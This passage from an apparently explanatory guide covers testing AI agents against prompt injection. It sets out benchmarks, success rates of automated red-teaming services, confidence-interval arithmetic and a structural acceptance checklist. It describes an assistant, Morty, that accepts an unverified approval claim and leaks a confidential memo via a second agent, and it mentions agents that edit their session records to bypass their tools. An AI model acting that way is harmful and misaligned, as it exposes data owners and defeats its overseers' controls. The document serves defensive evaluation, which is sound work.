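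These older benchmarks are also limited because an agent's next step rarely depends on what it reads, according to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). *AgentDyn* (2026) addresses this with tasks that force an agent to change its plan as it learns more. Ma and colleagues also describe DTap, which has over fifty simulated environments modelled on products such as PayPal and Google Workspace. AgentDojo is still useful for comparing a new defence with older ones, but a firm choosing a test should look for adaptive attacks and tasks that resemble its own.

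### What automated testing services find

Many firms will run an automated red-teaming service, which generates attacks and delivers them through an application's normal interfaces. In GreyZone, published in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues test these services in 46 scenarios on 10 real open-source applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant and an online shop. Each scenario has a security policy, an attacker's goal that would violate it, and limits on what the attacker can reach. A separate program checks the application's records and data to decide whether the violation occurred, whatever the service reports.

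Four services attempted each scenario three times, for a total of 552 valid runs.

| Service | Successful runs, out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios with at least one success, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 |

Between them, the four services succeeded in 18 scenarios. All four succeeded in 12 of these, so adding a second or third service brought only a few new findings. In four scenarios, only one service succeeded, and only in one run. No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, a smart home or a tool for managing server clusters.

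At least one of the four services made 18 of the 46 scenarios fail. Nobody knows how many of the other 28 have a weakness, so 18 of 46 is not a detection rate. Each service ran 54 times on the 18 scenarios known to have a weakness. The three leading services each succeeded in 35 of those runs and DeepTeam in 29, so a single run missed a known weakness between 35% and 46% of the time. The real miss rate is probably higher, because this calculation leaves out any weakness that all four services missed.

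One scenario shows that a clean report can mislead. An enterprise assistant called Morty served a group of ordinary employees, while a second agent held a confidential memo for managers. Promptfoo failed to extract the memo in all three of its runs, so a firm that stopped there would have had a clean report, but Promptfoo extracted it in a separate case study. Morty first refused an employee's request for the memo, then accepted the unsupported claim that a manager had approved the request. It asked the second agent for the memo without mentioning who wanted it or that their authority was in doubt. The second agent supplied the details, and Morty posted them to the group. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, here involving two agents.

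The services could send up to ten messages in a conversation but could plant only one injection in content such as an email or a review, whereas a real attacker can plant many. Zhou and colleagues write that a negative result means only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions. The success rates are also weak evidence about current models, since the applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A PyRIT run used less than two cents' worth of tokens, so a firm can afford many more than three runs.

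### How much a clean result proves

Claude resisted all 26 false directives and guests' notes in the hotel experiment when the tools had a hotel argument. That is a good result, but 26 trials can't establish that the failure rate is zero. With no failures in n trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval by the Wilson method, which Baig and colleagues used, is

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

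For 26 trials this gives 3.84 ÷ 29.84, or about 13%. If Claude's true failure rate were 13%, a run of 26 clean trials would still happen about 3% of the time.

More trials narrow the interval slowly. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which puts the upper end of the interval at 2.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes 381 trials without a successful attack, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,838. These numbers assume independent trials, so repeating one scenario a hundred times gives much less information than running a hundred different ones.

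Even a rate of 0.1% can mean many failures in a large service. Suppose agents handle a million exposed requests, meaning requests in which they read an attack. The expected number of failures is

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. A thousand badly worded replies may be tolerable, but a thousand emails that send one customer's invoices to another would not be.

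Both calculations assume that future attacks come from the same mix as the tests, with the same chance of success, so neither covers an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker looks for the rare attempt that works and reuses it, so the success rate over the next thousand attempts could be far above any rate the tests measured.

### Testing the model and checking the structure

Tests like these measure behaviour, and their results no longer apply once the model changes. Even models from one supplier behaved very differently in the hotel experiment, so the firm has to repeat its behavioural tests after every model update, including those its supplier makes.

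A structural check instead tests a rule that should hold whatever the model does. The absence of leaks under the hotel experiment's standing instruction was only an estimate of a rate, whereas removing the hotel argument made the request impossible through the tools, however many trials anyone ran. Baig and colleagues checked three such rules:

- **No tool accepts a tenant's name.** They inspected the list of arguments the server advertised and confirmed that the hotel was missing. The server also refused calls that included one anyway.
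- **Every read path applies the scope.** A program that analysed the code found that every tool reading the database went through the module that adds the tenant filter. The researchers also tried four ways of widening the filter, and every row that came back belonged to the permitted hotel.
- **Missing credentials return nothing.** An empty list of hotels produced a filter that no row could satisfy. A small coding error could instead leave the filter out, and the query would then return every hotel's rows.

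A test that passes when a server returns no data should be paired with one that passes only when the server returns the expected data, because a broken server that never returned anything would pass the first test. Baig and colleagues confirmed that a different list of hotels returned that list's own rows. They also showed that the live login system rejected bad credentials, but never tested whether it accepted good ones.

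Structural checks can also mislead if they leave out a path. The live memory service restricted some reads correctly but did not restrict fetching by identifier, so a check that covered only the restricted paths would have passed. In the hotel experiment, the agents that edited their session records never broke the rule about tool arguments, because they bypassed the tools. An analysis of the code applies only to the version analysed, so a tool added later needs a new check.

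An outdated description of the database is harder to notice. The hotel system's filter relied on a handwritten list of tables, which recorded where each table stored the hotel's number and whether it kept deleted rows. Three entries were wrong about deleted rows. One listed a table as removing deleted rows when it kept them, so agents received deleted records as if they were current. The tests now compare the list with the live database on every run.

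Some tests can't fail. An earlier version of the researchers' test for widened filters reported a hard-coded verdict, whatever the query returned. A firm can guard against this by removing the filter in a test copy and confirming that the test then fails.

A rule can also prevent leaks and still lead an agent to wrong answers. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. No data leaked, but an agent that added up the visible rows could give a hotel manager a badly wrong total. This is another reason to record whether the agent finished its task correctly.

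### An acceptance list

The list starts with checks that don't depend on the model, because a model update doesn't invalidate them and failing one can make a good model score irrelevant. The firm should repeat these checks when its code, database or network changes, and repeat the checks in the last four rows when the model changes too. It should record the date and the version tested with each piece of evidence.

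| Order | Boundary | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between customers | The arguments of every tool, and server logs of reads by every path with a credential for one customer | A tool lets the model choose the customer, or a missing credential returns data |
| 2 | Between users and stored memory | Attempts to read a forbidden memory by identifier, by search and through a saved conversation | One path returns what another refuses |
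| 3 | Between an agent and its tools | Each agent's credentials, permissions and expiry dates, with logs of refused calls | Agents share a credential, or it still works after the task ends |
| 4 | Between test and live systems | Network records of attempts to reach outside servers, and proof that live services reject test credentials | The only evidence of isolation is a statement in the prompt |
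| 5 | Between a decision and an action | The origin of every amount and recipient, and a comparison of each approved call with the call that ran | A refund uses an amount found only in a ticket, or an email differs from the one a person approved |
| 6 | Between one agent and the next | A customer's claim followed through the summary, the decision and the stored note | The claim loses its source, or an agent accepts an approval that nobody recorded |
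| 7 | Between untrusted content and the model | Attempts, allowed actions and finished tasks over many runs, including attacks adapted to the defence | The supplier gives only one success rate, or figures for an older model |
| 8 | Between the system and its testers | The attacks tried, the paths covered, the runs that failed to start, and a planted fault that the test caught | The report says "no issues found" and does not say what the test could have found |
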